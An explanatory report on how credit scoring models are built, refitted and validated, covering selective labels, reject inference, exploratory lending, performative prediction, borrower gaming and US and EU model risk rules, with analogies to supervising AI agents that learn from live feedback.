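# What Credit Scoring Regulation Shows About Supervising AI That Keeps Learning

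## How credit scoring models work, how often they are updated, and which rules apply

Credit scoring uses statistical models to rank loan applicants by their estimated risk of not repaying. Lenders use the scores to decide whom to approve, how much to lend and what interest to charge. The practice grew out of files that American firms kept in the late 1800s on borrowers' character and finances. From the 1950s, computers let lenders turn such files into statistical estimates. Congress then passed the Fair Credit Reporting Act in 1970 and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1974, as Mwesigwa, Jackson and Csikszentmihalyi (2026) recount in *Risk, Data, Alignment*, a study of lenders in Kenya.

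Lending is relevant to supervising AI because lenders rebuild their models using the results of earlier decisions, and must satisfy rules on explanation, validation and discrimination as they do so. Developers of AI agents (software that takes actions on a user's behalf) face a related problem when they let an agent adjust itself from live feedback. However, banks rarely let underwriting models, which decide loan applications, learn continuously. They update them in steps, and staff decide whether to use each new version. The lending record is therefore mostly evidence about stepwise change, and supports only indirect conclusions about continuous learning.

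### From past loans to a decision

A developer starts with a table of past loans. Each row holds what the lender knew on the day the borrower applied. In the United States, most of this information comes from credit bureaus, the companies that collect repayment records. *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models in Consumer Credit Underwriting* (2026), which the nonprofit research center FinRegLab wrote with a working group of large US banks, lists the usual inputs: payment history, the share of available credit in use, the length of the credit history, the mix of account types, and recent applications for new credit.

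Each row also needs a label recording how the loan turned out, commonly whether the borrower fell 90 days behind within 12 months of receiving the money. *PDx* (Amed, Chan and Banerjee, 2025) points out that this definition creates a delay. A loan made last month has no label yet, so even the newest training data are a year old. Bad outcomes are also scarce. Fewer than 10 percent of borrowers worldwide fall behind, according to FinRegLab, and most banks aim for a much lower rate, so a developer needs a large number of loans to have enough defaults to learn from.

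The traditional method is logistic regression. It estimates the probability of default, *p*, from the inputs *x* with one weight *b* for each:

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + … + *b*ₖ*x*ₖ

Fitting the model means finding the weights that make the recorded outcomes most probable. Newer machine learning models drop the assumption that each input has one steady effect. A popular kind, gradient-boosted trees, adds up many small if-then trees, each fitted to the errors of the trees before it. Such a model can treat a late payment as a weaker warning on a card the borrower hardly uses than on a card in daily use. Before releasing either type of model, developers test it on loans left out of the training data, preferably from a later period.

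Suppose an applicant wants to borrow $5,000. She uses 85 percent of her available credit, paid one bill late in the past year, has a four-year credit history and recently applied for two cards. A hypothetical fitted model starts from −3.9 and adds 1.5 times the share of credit in use, 0.6 for the late payment and 0.15 for each recent application, then subtracts 0.05 for each year of history. Her total is −1.925, which corresponds to a default probability of about 12.7 percent, or odds of about 6.9 to 1 that she will repay.

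Lenders usually convert such odds into points. On a scale where 600 stands for odds of ten to one and every 40 points double the odds, she scores 578. The lender then applies a cut-off, which is a business decision and not part of the model. In FinRegLab's example, a lender approves everyone at 700 or above, rejects everyone below 600 and looks more closely at those in between. A lender with that policy would turn her down and never learn whether she would have repaid, a gap that statisticians call selective labels.

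A credit score ranks people by risk more reliably than it predicts losses. In a recession, people with the same score are less likely to repay than before, so lenders often raise the minimum score they accept to hold losses steady. They can also recalibrate, which means changing the default probability attached to each score. Neither step changes how the model ranks applicants by risk.

A lender entering a new market may have no past loans to learn from. A data scientist who has built scoring systems in several African markets told Mwesigwa and colleagues that the first model is then an "expert scorecard", in which experienced credit officers assign the points by judgment. Those judgments can be badly wrong. A Nairobi startup, which the researchers call Moonshot, based its first model for new borrowers mainly on how much money flowed through their accounts, expecting that people with large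 flows would easily repay loans of 500 shillings, about $4. One team member recalled that only about 20 percent of the loans were repaid. The team concluded that customers with large flows cared little about small penalties and owed money to five or six lenders at once. The startup could have corrected its assumption only with repayment data, which it had to make loans to get.

### Four degrees of updating

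A fixed model keeps its weights until the lender retires it. An applicant who scored 578 in January would score 578 in December with the same credit file, no matter how much borrowers in general had changed.

In a periodic refit, staff keep the model's design and re-estimate its weights on newer loans. They then compare the new version with the old one and decide whether to release it. Suppose heavy use of available credit has become a weaker warning sign in recent data, so its weight falls from 1.5 to 1.0 while the other weights stay the same. The same applicant now scores 603, which moves her from automatic rejection to further review even though her circumstances haven't changed.

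In automated refit, software carries out that routine. Amed and colleagues criticize the usual practice of retraining a model only after its performance has clearly dropped, and propose a monthly contest to choose the model in use, called the "champion". Each month the software retrains rival models on the latest data, tests them on loans from a later period than the training data, and installs the winner. The researchers tried this with logistic regression, two tree-based methods and neural networks, on data from peer-to-peer, business and car loans. The tree-based models identified defaulters best but needed frequent updates to stay ahead, while logistic regression and neural networks lost more accuracy over time. The experiment shows that such a pipeline can work, but not how many lenders use one. People still write the rule for choosing the winner, and each version is a separate model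 that they can store, inspect and restore.

An online learning system has no separate versions. It adjusts its weights as outcomes arrive, and nobody decides whether to release each change. Two people with identical files who applied an hour apart could get different scores, and to explain either score later, a lender would need a record of the system's exact state when it produced that score. FinRegLab reports that banks do not widely use online learning for underwriting because of concerns that they cannot manage its risks effectively. Batch training gives them a natural point to study changes in the data and finish compliance checks before a new version goes live.

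Caution about risk may not be the only reason lenders update underwriting models slowly. A lender that waits 12 months to label each loan gains little from hourly updates. Even a monthly retrain adds only the loans that have just turned a year old, unless the lender accepts an earlier signal such as a first missed payment. An AI agent, by contrast, can receive feedback within seconds. The slow pace of underwriting models thus reflects some mixture of supervision and slow feedback, and an agent's developer who copied the banks' rules would inherit only the supervision.

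### How often lenders update

The best recent account of US practice comes from the same FinRegLab framework, whose working group included Citibank, Fifth Third Bank, JPMorgan Chase and Synchrony. Some banks regularly issue new tables of the odds for each score, so that credit staff can see when to recalibrate or move a cut-off. Some also refit the model periodically to check whether newer data would improve it, and many have set conditions under which a refit can skip full validation. Banks refit underwriting models less often than marketing or fraud models, because marketing material changes often and fraudsters change their methods as soon as a bank learns to spot them.

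This is testimony from a few large institutions about what "some" and "many" banks do. It suggests that banks update fraud and marketing models more often than underwriting models, but it is weaker evidence of how often they update any of them, because it gives no intervals in months and no count of banks. It also doesn't show why underwriting models lag, because they differ from fraud and marketing models both in how fast conditions change and in how strictly the law regulates them.

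Deployment also takes time. In a 2023 survey of consumer lenders cited in Experian's *Improving Your Credit Risk Machine Learning Model Deployment*, 33 percent needed one to two months to deploy a model and 29 percent needed three to six. The full process, from development to deployment, often took up to 15 months. Experian sells lending software and benefits if the process looks slow, so these figures are best treated as rough. A developer who started with year-old loans and took 15 months would launch a model whose newest training data was 27 months old.

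Updates can be more frequent in Kenya. Mwesigwa and colleagues did fieldwork among lenders and startups in Nairobi from February to November 2025 and held 32 interviews with 30 people. Their interviewees distinguished application models, which assess new borrowers, from behavioral models, which use a customer's record with the lender to predict repayment of the next loan. A data scientist at one of the country's largest banks said the bank updated its behavioral models monthly across all loan categories. Moonshot, which had at least 15 models, updated them less regularly. Its team relied more on getting the basic assumptions about borrowers' psychology right.

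Credit scoring models were updated partly because borrowers reacted to them. At one large bank, customers had worked out that busier accounts earned higher credit limits and could raise their own by moving money around. The bank added other inputs that cap how much account activity can raise a limit, and it based 85 percent of the final score on credit bureau data. Most interviewees said they updated regularly to catch drift, meaning changes since the model was built in borrowers or in how their behavior relates to repayment.

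The monthly figure comes from one interviewee at one bank and concerns existing customers. It does not show that anyone refitted a model for new applicants every month, and the study does not specify whether an "update" re-estimated the weights or only adjusted the scale. Product design probably also affects how often models are updated. Moonshot's products included loans of seven and 28 days, and the outcome of a seven-day loan is known within weeks, while a US card account may take a year. The case does show that a large bank with a catalog of scoring models can make monthly updates.

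There is much less evidence on US nonbank lenders, such as online loan companies. FinRegLab's *The Use of Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2021) drew on interviews with banks, nonbanks and software vendors. It found machine learning more established among nonbanks, which it attributed partly to newer technology and partly to lighter supervision. Some nonbanks had also built far larger models. The online lender Upstart, for example, went from 23 variables in 2014 to more than 1,000 by the end of 2020. FinRegLab wrote that retraining typically happened offline, with oversight similar to that for a new model. Its source was a letter from the Bank Policy Institute, a trade group for banks, so it is weak evidence about nonbanks. The study is also five years old and does not report how often nonbank lenders refitted their models. Nonbanks have more freedom than banks to update quickly,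 but it is unclear how much they use it.

### Which rules apply to whom

US consumer protection law covers both banks and nonbanks, although nonbanks that federal agencies do not examine receive less federal oversight. But federal guidance on model risk management (how a bank validates, approves, monitors and documents its models) is addressed only to banks. FinRegLab noted in 2021 that nonbanks may still adopt some of these practices because the investors who fund or buy their loans can ask for them.

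On April 17, 2026, the three federal bank regulators replaced their 2011 guidance with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The bank working group's framework describes the rules as they stood days earlier, so its practices developed under the 2011 guidance. According to the attached *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, the new version will matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, sets no enforceable standards, and does not cover generative or agentic AI.

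The table lists the main rules in the United States and the European Union. Disparate impact, in the fourth row, occurs when a neutral practice disadvantages a protected group without adequate justification.

| Rule | What it covers | Who enforces it | Lenders it reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B | Discrimination; reasons for refusal | Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, bank regulators, Federal Trade Commission, Justice Department; applicants can sue | US banks and nonbanks, for consumer and business credit |
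| Fair Credit Reporting Act | Use of credit reports and scores | Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, Federal Trade Commission, bank regulators, states; consumers can sue over some breaches | US lenders that use consumer credit reports |
| US model risk guidance | Validation, monitoring and governance of models | Not enforceable itself; bank regulators can act on unsafe practices or breaches of law | Banks, chiefly those above $30 billion in assets |
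| State discrimination law | Discrimination, in some states including disparate impact | State attorneys general and civil rights agencies; private suits in some states | Lenders doing business in the state, with federal limits on state power over national banks |
| EU bank capital rules | Banks' own default models, where these set capital requirements | European Central Bank and national bank supervisors | EU banks with permission to use their own models |
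| EU AI Act | AI that assesses individuals' creditworthiness, a "high-risk" use | National authorities, normally the financial supervisor where the lender is a regulated financial firm | Banks and nonbanks that provide or use such systems in the EU |

A US bank and a US online loan company would both have to explain to the applicant who scored 578 why they refused her, and neither could lawfully refuse her because of her race or sex. But only the bank would be covered by federal guidance that calls for independent experts to challenge the model that produced her score, and that guidance applies chiefly to large banks.

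## How lending decisions shape the data a model learns from

Selective labels limit what a lender can learn from its repayment records. Let *X* stand for what the lender recorded about an applicant, *D* for its decision (1 for approval, 0 for refusal) and *Y* for the outcome (1 for default, 0 for repayment). The lender sees *X* and *D* for everyone who applies, but it sees *Y* only where *D* = 1. A model fitted to those records therefore estimates

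P(*Y* = 1 | *X*, *D* = 1),

the default rate among approved applicants with characteristics *X*. To decide about the next applicant, the lender needs P(*Y* = 1 | *X*), the default rate among everyone with those characteristics.

The two rates are equal if the lender approved at least some people with that *X* and if, among people with the same *X*, approval was unrelated to who would repay. A strict cut-off on a score computed from *X* meets the second condition because it treats people with the same *X* alike. But it fails the first for everyone below the cut-off, where the lender has no outcomes and can only extrapolate from safer applicants.

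Human discretion breaks the second condition. Suppose 100 applicants have identical files and 20 of them would default. A loan officer who meets them notices that 50 have steady work and 50 do not. In the steady group 5 would default, and in the other group 15 would. The officer approves 40 people from the steady group and 10 from the other. About 7 of those 50 borrowers default, so a model trained on the loans estimates a 14 percent default rate for applicants with this file. If the lender then replaces the officer with the model and approves all 100, 20 will default. The same bias appears when a new model leaves out an input that an older model relied on to reject applicants.

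### How an early mistake can last

Suppose a lender refuses anyone whose predicted default rate is above 20 percent. It starts lending to people with less than a year of credit history, whose true default rate is 15 percent. By bad luck, 6 of the first 20 borrowers default. The refitted model puts the group's default rate at 30 percent, so the lender stops lending to them.

Twenty loans are weak evidence, and the 95 percent interval around that estimate runs from about 10 to 50 percent, a range that includes the true rate. More loans would have corrected the estimate, but the lender has stopped making them.

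Luck this bad is fairly common. If the true default rate is 15 percent, 6 or more of 20 borrowers will default about 7 percent of the time. The estimate would also exceed the cut-off with 5 defaults, and the chance of 5 or more is about 17 percent. A lender that judged each of 100 such segments on its first 20 loans would wrongly close about 17 of them.

When a model underestimates a segment's default rate, the error tends to correct itself. If a segment with a true rate of 25 percent looks safe at first, the lender keeps lending, borrowers default and the estimate rises. The errors that remain after years of refitting therefore tend to be refusals of people who would have repaid. An AI agent that gave up on a useful tool after a few early failures would similarly miss the evidence that it works.

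Checks on approved loans will not reveal the mistake. If the model predicts that 8 percent of the remaining borrowers will default and 8 percent do, it looks accurate. Measured accuracy may even improve, because the lender has excluded the segment where the predictions were least accurate.

Retraining can also make an error larger. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) gives an extreme example in which every applicant would repay. Nine in ten applicants have *x* = −1 and the rest have *x* = +1. The lender's model estimates the probability of repayment as 1 / (1 + e^(−θ*x*)), where θ is the model's only weight and lies between zero and some maximum. The lender approves anyone for whom θ*x* is at least zero.

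If the lender could see every outcome, the best available weight would be zero, and it would approve everyone. But a lender that starts with any positive weight approves only the people with *x* = +1. They all repay, so the next refit pushes the weight to its maximum. If the maximum is 5, the model gives nine-tenths of the population less than a 1 percent chance of repaying. The example depends on a very crude model, which lacks the constant term that would let it predict repayment for everyone. It proves that the error can be as large as the model allows, but doesn't show how large the error usually is.

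### Estimating how refused applicants would have repaid

Lenders can try to estimate whether refused applicants would have repaid, a practice called reject inference. In the simplest version, the lender applies its current model to those applicants and treats the predictions as real outcomes. This assumes that refused applicants would repay at the same rate as approved applicants with the same model inputs.

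That procedure would make the estimate for the closed segment look more certain without adding any real data. Suppose the lender refuses another 180 people and fills in their outcomes at the predicted 30 percent. This adds 54 imaginary defaults to the 6 real ones. The next refit then uses 60 defaults among 200 applicants, which gives a 95 percent interval of about 24 to 36 percent. This interval is narrower than before and no longer includes the true rate.

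In the loan officer's case, reject inference would instead underestimate defaults. The model would assign a default rate of 14 percent to the 50 people the officer turned away, when 13 of them, or 26 percent, would have defaulted.

Reject inference is hard to test on real applicants because nobody knows whether the refused ones would have repaid. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) describes an experiment with 7,414 applications to CommBank, an Australian bank, from people with no previous relationship with it. The researchers trained one model to predict which applications the bank funded, and another, on funded applicants only, to predict default. They used these models to simulate decisions and outcomes, then hid the outcomes of the simulated refusals and tried to learn without them. Such a test can show whether a method recovers outcomes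 that follow the pattern among funded applicants, but it can't test the uncertain assumption that real refused applicants follow that pattern too.

A more cautious lender could predict a range for each refused applicant's chance of repayment instead of a single figure. Valdrighi and colleagues do this by assuming a limit on how fast that chance can change as the inputs change. Suppose approved applicants with a score of 600 repay 80 percent of the time, and each 20-point difference in score can change that rate by at most 10 percentage points. Someone with a score of 580 must have a repayment chance between 70 and 90 percent. At 540 the range widens to between 50 and 100 percent, so the lender knows much less about people far below its cut-off. Valdrighi and colleagues acknowledge, however, that a lender with a strict cut-off cannot learn the limit from approved applicants alone. In one version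 of their experiment, they estimated it from a small set of applicants accepted at random.

Another possible source of data is credit bureau records, which may show how refused applicants handled loans from other lenders. These are real outcomes, but only for people whom another lender approved, perhaps using information the first lender lacked. People whom everyone refused are still missing. The loans may also differ in size, length or interest rate from those the first lender offers, and a borrower who defaults on an expensive loan might have repaid a cheaper one.

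Mwesigwa and colleagues note that borrowers in Kenya have changed SIM cards, which serve as identification, and refinanced digital loans by borrowing elsewhere. A new SIM card can split one person's history in two. Refinancing can make a loan look safely repaid when the debt has only moved to another lender.

### Lending in order to learn

The remaining option is exploration, in which the lender deliberately approves some people its model would refuse. *Profitable Bandits* (2018) describes the dilemma as a choice between using new clients to improve risk estimates and treating them according to the risk estimated when they arrive. If the lender selects these people at random, with a known probability, it can also correct for the small size of the sample. For example, if it approves one in 20 of the people below the cut-off, each of those loans represents 20 applicants.

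Suppose the lender makes 200 exploratory loans in the segment it closed. At the true rate of 15 percent, about 30 borrowers default. The usual formula for a 95 percent interval gives

0.15 ± 1.96 × √(0.15 × 0.85 / 200) = 0.15 ± 0.0495.

The upper bound is 19.95 percent, just below the cut-off, so the lender can reopen the segment. This calculation leaves out the first 20 loans, since their poor results are the only reason the lender is rechecking the segment.

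The margin is very thin, since 31 defaults would put the upper bound at 20.5 percent. With 200 loans, the lender therefore has only slightly better than even odds of reopening a segment it should never have closed. Making 400 loans, with about 60 defaults, would raise those odds to nearly four in five.

On loans of $5,000, 30 defaults put up to $150,000 of principal at risk. The net cost depends on what the other 170 loans earn. *Reinforcement Learning in Credit Scoring and Underwriting* (2022), a simulation study, gives the lender 0.2 for each repaid loan and subtracts 0.8 for each default, so the lender breaks even at a 20 percent default rate. If those figures are shares of the amount lent, the 200 loans earn a profit of $50,000. If the first estimate had been right, 60 borrowers would have defaulted and the lender would have lost $100,000. The lender has to commit money before it knows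 the true default rate, and if each outcome takes a year to arrive, it may make all 200 loans before it sees the first result.

A lender can reduce the cost of exploring by doing less of it as it becomes more certain. In Thompson sampling, software draws a default rate at random from the range the evidence still allows, then acts as if that rate were true. After 6 defaults in 20 loans, and with no prior view of the rate, there is about an 11 percent chance that the true rate is below 20 percent, so a lender with that cutoff would approve about 11 percent of the segment's next applicants. That share would rise if they repaid and fall if they defaulted.

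The simulations in *Reinforcement Learning in Credit Scoring and Underwriting* suggest that the value of deliberate exploration depends on who applies. With a fixed pool of applicants and one approval per round, a "greedy" learner that always approved the applicant it rated highest never found the right model, while two methods that explored did. When new applicants kept arriving and the lender approved several at a time, the greedy learner performed very well, because the variety among new applicants provided much of the exploration it lacked. This variety helps when a model can apply what it learns from one applicant to others, but it would do little for a segment that the lender judges only on that segment's own record.

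A digital lender in Nigeria has approved applicants below its credit-score threshold as part of a randomized trial. *Instant Loans Can Lift Subjective Well-Being* (2022) reports that the trial included 46,937 people, a random 8 percent of new applicants between August 2019 and February 2020. The lender automatically approved half of them, whatever their credit score, and held the other half to its normal threshold. It also randomly set the maximum first loan at one of five amounts between about $2.75 and $35.75.

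The researchers wanted to know how loans affect borrowers, but the same design also produces repayment records for people the lender would normally refuse. The experiment was also affordable. If the five amounts were equally likely, and every automatically approved applicant had borrowed the maximum and repaid nothing, the lender would have lost about $400,000. A lender that makes $5,000 loans would risk that much on 80 borrowers. It could test applicants with smaller loans, but someone who repays $10 may not repay $5,000.

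Random approval also raises ethical objections. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) gives the example of a bail decision that depends on a coin flip. Exploration is easier to justify in lending in one respect, because a lender can approve extra people without refusing anyone at random. But a loan harms a borrower who cannot repay it. US law limits exploration for this reason in some products: under Regulation Z, card issuers must consider whether an applicant can make the minimum payments, and mortgage lenders must make a reasonable, good-faith judgment that the borrower can repay.

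### When the decision changes the borrower

Loans change people's prospects as well as what the lender observes, though the discussion so far has treated each applicant's chance of repaying as fixed. In *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (2018), Lydia Liu and colleagues modeled this effect through credit scores. A borrower's score rises after repayment and falls after default, while a refused applicant's score stays the same.

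Valdrighi and colleagues built on that model in November 2026. In one of their simulations, repayment adds 75 points and default subtracts 150. A borrower who repays with probability *p* can then expect her score to change by

75*p* − 150(1 − *p*) = 225*p* − 150.

An applicant's credit score rises on average if *p*, her chance of repaying the loan, is above two-thirds, or about 67 percent. The lender in the simulation earns 1 on a repaid loan and loses 5 on a default, so it breaks even when *p* is five-sixths, or about 83 percent. Between those two thresholds, the applicant can expect to gain from a loan that loses the lender money. At 75 percent, her expected gain is 19 points and the lender's expected loss is 0.5. Below 67 percent, both can expect to lose, so a policy that approves more people from a disadvantaged group can leave the group with lower scores, as Liu and colleagues warned.

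A refusal may also lower the applicant's score. *FairSense* (She, Biswas and colleagues, 2025), which presents a tool for simulating such feedback, notes that a refused applicant may apply to several other lenders, and that the resulting credit checks lower her score further. In the hypothetical scoring model described earlier, each recent application costs about 9 points. If the applicant with 578 points tried three more lenders, her score would fall to 552 with no change in her finances, and the next lender would consider her riskier partly because the first had refused her.

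The November study examines when approving more people from the disadvantaged group would leave a lender better off, once its decisions have changed its applicants. The reasoning is clearest for someone exactly at the break-even point, whose first loan brings the lender no expected profit. If she repays, her score rises and so, in the model, does her chance of repaying next time. If that chance rises from 83 to 90 percent, the lender's expected profit on a second loan is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.4. If she defaults, the lender can refuse her next time and lose nothing more. Lending to her, or to someone slightly riskier, therefore has a value that a single round of data does not show.

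Valdrighi and colleagues used Federal Reserve data on the credit scores and repayment of Black and white Americans to simulate 500,000 applicants. Each refusal lowered an applicant's score by 50 points. They compared policies that put different weights on the refusal rate of the worse-off group, with a separate cut-off for each group. When repayment raised a score by 75 points, for any policy with a weight below about 0.19 there was a fairer policy that benefited the lender, the worse-off group or both, without making either worse off. At that weight, the cut-off for Black applicants fell from about 655 to 580, while the cut-off for white applicants stayed the same.

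This argument concerns possible effects and depends on a generous assumption. In the model, everyone in a group with a given score is equally likely to repay, however they reached that score, so a borrower who gains 75 points becomes safer to lend to. If repaying one loan improved her score without improving her finances, the lender's gain on the second loan would disappear. The simulation covers only one round of changes. The paper also notes that the law may restrict separate cut-offs for different groups.

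In another, more troubling simulation, they assumed that repaying a loan left a borrower's score unchanged and defaulting cut it by 150 points. They judged the lender by its accuracy, counting both bad loans and refusals of people who would have repaid as errors. Approving more Black applicants then improved accuracy while lowering those applicants' chances of repaying in future. When borrowers defaulted, their scores fell, and refusing them afterwards counted as correct. A measure based on profits and losses from approved loans showed no such gain. A lender that judges its updates by accuracy alone could therefore count harm to its customers as an improvement.

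### Refitting on a population that responds

Credit scoring is an example of performative prediction, in which deploying a model changes the population whose outcomes it predicts. Juan Perdomo and colleagues set out the theory in 2020. Refitting a model to the population that results from its use produces a new model. Using the new model changes the population again, so another refit is needed.

Repeated refitting may settle on a "performatively stable" model, one that best fits the population it produces, so that refitting no longer changes it. Suppose borrowers inflate their account activity when it earns points, and the best new weight on activity is always 1 − 0.5*w*, where *w* is the current weight. Starting from 1, successive refits give 0.5, 0.75 and 0.625, and approach two-thirds. If borrowers respond three times as strongly, the best new weight is 1 − 1.5*w*, and the refits give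 −0.5, 1.75 and −1.625, with swings that keep growing.

Perdomo and colleagues proved a general version of this result. Let ε measure how far the population moves when the model changes, β how sensitive the fit is to changes in the data, and γ how sharply error rises as the model moves away from the best fit. If εβ/γ is below 1, each refit multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. The stable model can still be far from the best one, because a different model might have produced a population that was easier to predict.

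The theorem assumes that the lender sees everyone's outcome. In October 2026, Valdrighi and colleagues studied what happens when the lender sees outcomes only for approved applicants. They showed that the model eventually stays within κ/(1 − η) of the stable one, where η is εβ/γ and κ is the largest error that missing outcomes can add in one refit. The long-run error is at most twice κ when customers respond weakly (η = 0.5), but it can be ten times κ when η = 0.9. Missing outcomes for refused applicants are therefore a greater concern for a lender whose customers react strongly to its model.

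That bound applies to their cautious method, which uses ranges for refused applicants and is designed for the worst case. They tested it in a simulated loan market with 100,000 applicants per round and 400 refits. Of the methods tested, it came closest to matching the performance of a model that had data on every outcome. Training only on approved applicants did worse, and reusing data from earlier rounds barely helped, presumably because earlier models had refused many of the same people. A standard statistical correction for missing outcomes failed completely. The researchers suspect this was due to the strict cut-off, since such corrections normally require every applicant to have some chance of approval.

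The market was simple, and in the main tests the researchers gave their method the true limit on how fast repayment chances vary. The results held up when that figure was wrong by half in either direction. The time scale is harder to apply to lending. At one refit a month, 400 rounds would take 33 years, and the economy would change for other reasons in that time. A system that updates from live feedback could complete 400 rounds in a day, and so reach a stable model or swing out of control before anyone reviewed it.

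### Applicants who adapt to the score

Some borrowers respond to a score in ways that make them safer, such as paying down a card. Others change only the inputs, like the Kenyan bank customers who moved money around to make their accounts look busy. Paying down debt changes *X* and can leave P(*Y* | *X*) unchanged, so a model can remain accurate. Gaming the score changes P(*Y* | *X*), because a busy account no longer indicates what it did when the lender collected its training data.

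*Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) cites a press report of a fraudster who used 30 SIM cards to work out a digital lender's approval rules and took $30,000 in a day. To measure more ordinary manipulation, the researchers gave 1,557 people in Nairobi a smartphone app that recorded how they used their phones. Because financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, they paid people based on the app's predictions about them, offering, for example, up to 1,000 shillings (about $10) for appearing to be a high earner.

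They first paid participants to change single behaviors, such as sending more texts, to find out how costly each was to alter. In their model, a person changes a behavior until the effort of one more change equals the reward, so

change in behavior = reward per action / cost parameter.

The standard rule for predicting income subtracted 0.395 cents for each text a person sent and added 0.625 cents for each call. The estimated cost parameters for changing these behaviors were 0.035 for texts and 0.48 for calls, so the model predicts that an average participant who knew the rule would send 11 fewer texts in a week but make only about one more call. Björkegren and colleagues used such estimates to build "strategy-robust" rules, which rely less on behavior that is easy to fake.

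They then tested both kinds of rule, telling some participants the exact formula and others only what the app was trying to guess. Across all the predicted traits, the standard rules had a typical error of $3.78 when participants did not know the formula and $4.64 when they did, an increase of 23 percent. Strategy-robust rules with a public formula had an error of $4.13, 9.3 percent above that of the standard rules with a secret formula. For income alone, the difference between the two public rules was too small to distinguish from chance.

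Keeping the formula secret worked partly because participants were bad at guessing which behavior it rewarded. When they couldn't see the formula, only 38.5 percent of the estimated changes in their behavior went in the rewarded direction, compared with 75.4 percent when they could. However, lenders cannot rely fully on secrecy, because they must give refused applicants reasons and a determined fraudster can test a system repeatedly.

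The experiment is good evidence that disclosure makes gaming easier and that lenders can plan for gaming. Its percentages may not apply to credit, because the rewards were small, each challenge lasted a week, and phone use explained less than 3 percent of the variation in income even before anyone tried to game it.

*Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (2021) cites participants' erratic responses in an earlier version of the experiment as evidence against the standard theory of gaming, in which every applicant knows the rule and responds perfectly. The existence of a stable scoring model in that theory depends on everyone behaving this way. Proofs that refitting will settle on a stable model are therefore weaker guides to a real loan market, where some applicants game the score expertly, some try and fail, and others ignore it.

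Companies usually respond to gaming by keeping the rule secret and retraining it often. Björkegren and colleagues simulated repeated retraining using the behavior they had measured. Performance nearly matched that of the strategy-robust rule after about four rounds, then began to decline. The decline was small for income, but for the intelligence test the model ended up worse than if it had never been retrained. Each retraining adjusted for the previous round of gaming but did not account for the gaming it would provoke.

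## Independent validation and bank examination

Refitting a model won't expose what is wrong with the records it learned from, because each new version draws on the same records. Banks therefore assign people who did not build a model to test it before use, which is called validation. Government examiners then review how well banks do this. For 15 years US banks organized the work around the Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), which bankers call SR 11-7. In April 2026 the regulators replaced it with a shorter and looser text, SR 26-2.

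### How a bank validates a scoring model

Validators start with a written statement of the model's purpose and judge the model against it. For the hypothetical scoring model described earlier, the purpose might be to rank applicants for unsecured loans of up to $10,000 by their chance of falling 90 days behind on payments within a year. If the bank later used the model to set credit limits for existing cardholders, the results could be poor even if the model contained no errors. In 2011, the Federal Reserve identified such misuse as one of the two main sources of model risk, along with errors in the model itself.

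Next, validators rebuild the model from the developers' data and instructions. If their version gives 590 points to an applicant who originally scored 578, the instructions are incomplete or someone has made a mistake. FinRegLab reports that this basic step is harder with machine learning, because training involves more random choices and relies on open-source software that changes often. Online learning would make it harder still, because the model validators rebuilt on Monday might no longer be the one in use on Tuesday.

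Validators then examine the model's "conceptual soundness", meaning whether its data, inputs and structure make sense for the purpose. They look for faults such as leakage, where the training data contain information the lender won't have when it decides. A count of calls from the bank's collections department would predict default very well in old records, but a new applicant has received no such calls. For complex models, many banks use tools such as partial dependence plots, which show how the average prediction changes as one input varies. If predicted risk fell as missed payments rose, the developers would have to explain why.

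The main numerical test uses loans made after those in the training data. Suppose the model predicts that 8 percent of 2,000 later borrowers will default. If that is right and borrowers default independently, the number of defaults will fall between about 136 and 184 in 95 percent of such tests. A result of 200 would suggest that the model is faulty or that the economy has changed, and validators would have to work out which.

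Like any check on approved loans, this test cannot identify good borrowers whom the bank has stopped serving. Some lenders add a "swap-set" analysis, which compares the applicants whom only the new model would approve with those whom only the old one would. It can't show how the newly approved applicants would repay, but validators can use it to count how many of the new approvals rest on extrapolation.

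Some banks also require a simpler model as a benchmark. One way to compare the two models is to pair borrowers who defaulted with borrowers who repaid and count how often each model rated the defaulter as riskier. If a machine learning model gets 78 percent of pairs right and a logistic regression gets 77 percent, validators would ask whether the extra point justifies a model that is harder to explain and reproduce. FinRegLab found that banks differ on how large the improvement needs to be.

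The last internal step is sign-off by the validation group, which is separate from the developers. Under the 2011 guidance, a bank was supposed to keep a seriously flawed model out of use, or under very tight limits, until the flaw was fixed, and to reject the model if the flaw was too deep to fix. An objection at this stage, for example to the choice of training data, can force major rework, so many banks let validators comment while developers are still building. This saves time, but validators who helped shape a model may find it harder to reject.

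Examiners come from outside the bank. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, described their work in a legal decision, *Board of Governors of the Federal Reserve System* (2019). The Federal Reserve inspects banks on site, monitors them remotely and keeps full-time examiners at the largest ones. These examiners can read documents that applicants, investors and researchers never see, including validation reports, the bank's list of models and its record of exceptions to policy. They can check whether validators raised serious problems and whether anyone acted on them, without having to rebuild every model.

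### Why challenge needs skill, independence and authority

Regulators call the standard for this kind of review "effective challenge". In 2011 they wrote that it depends on competence, incentives and influence. The Federal Reserve now lists much the same things: expertise, independence and the standing to bring about change. Each is of little use without the others. A validator without statistical training may not notice leakage, and one whose bonus depends on loan growth has a reason to ignore it. A skilled, disinterested validator who cannot delay a launch can only report it.

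A case at JPMorgan Chase shows what can happen when all three are weak, although it involved a trading model rather than a credit scoring model. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013) describes how one of the bank's units exceeded its limit on value at risk in January 2012. Value at risk is an estimate of how much a portfolio might lose over a set period. The bank temporarily raised the limit, and the unit's traders and analysts rushed a new model through approval. The new model made the portfolio look half as risky, and the unit then added tens of billions of dollars in new positions. The bank withdrew the model in May after losses helped to expose serious flaws in it. The trades cost JPMorgan $6.2 billion, according to the Los Angeles Times (2013).

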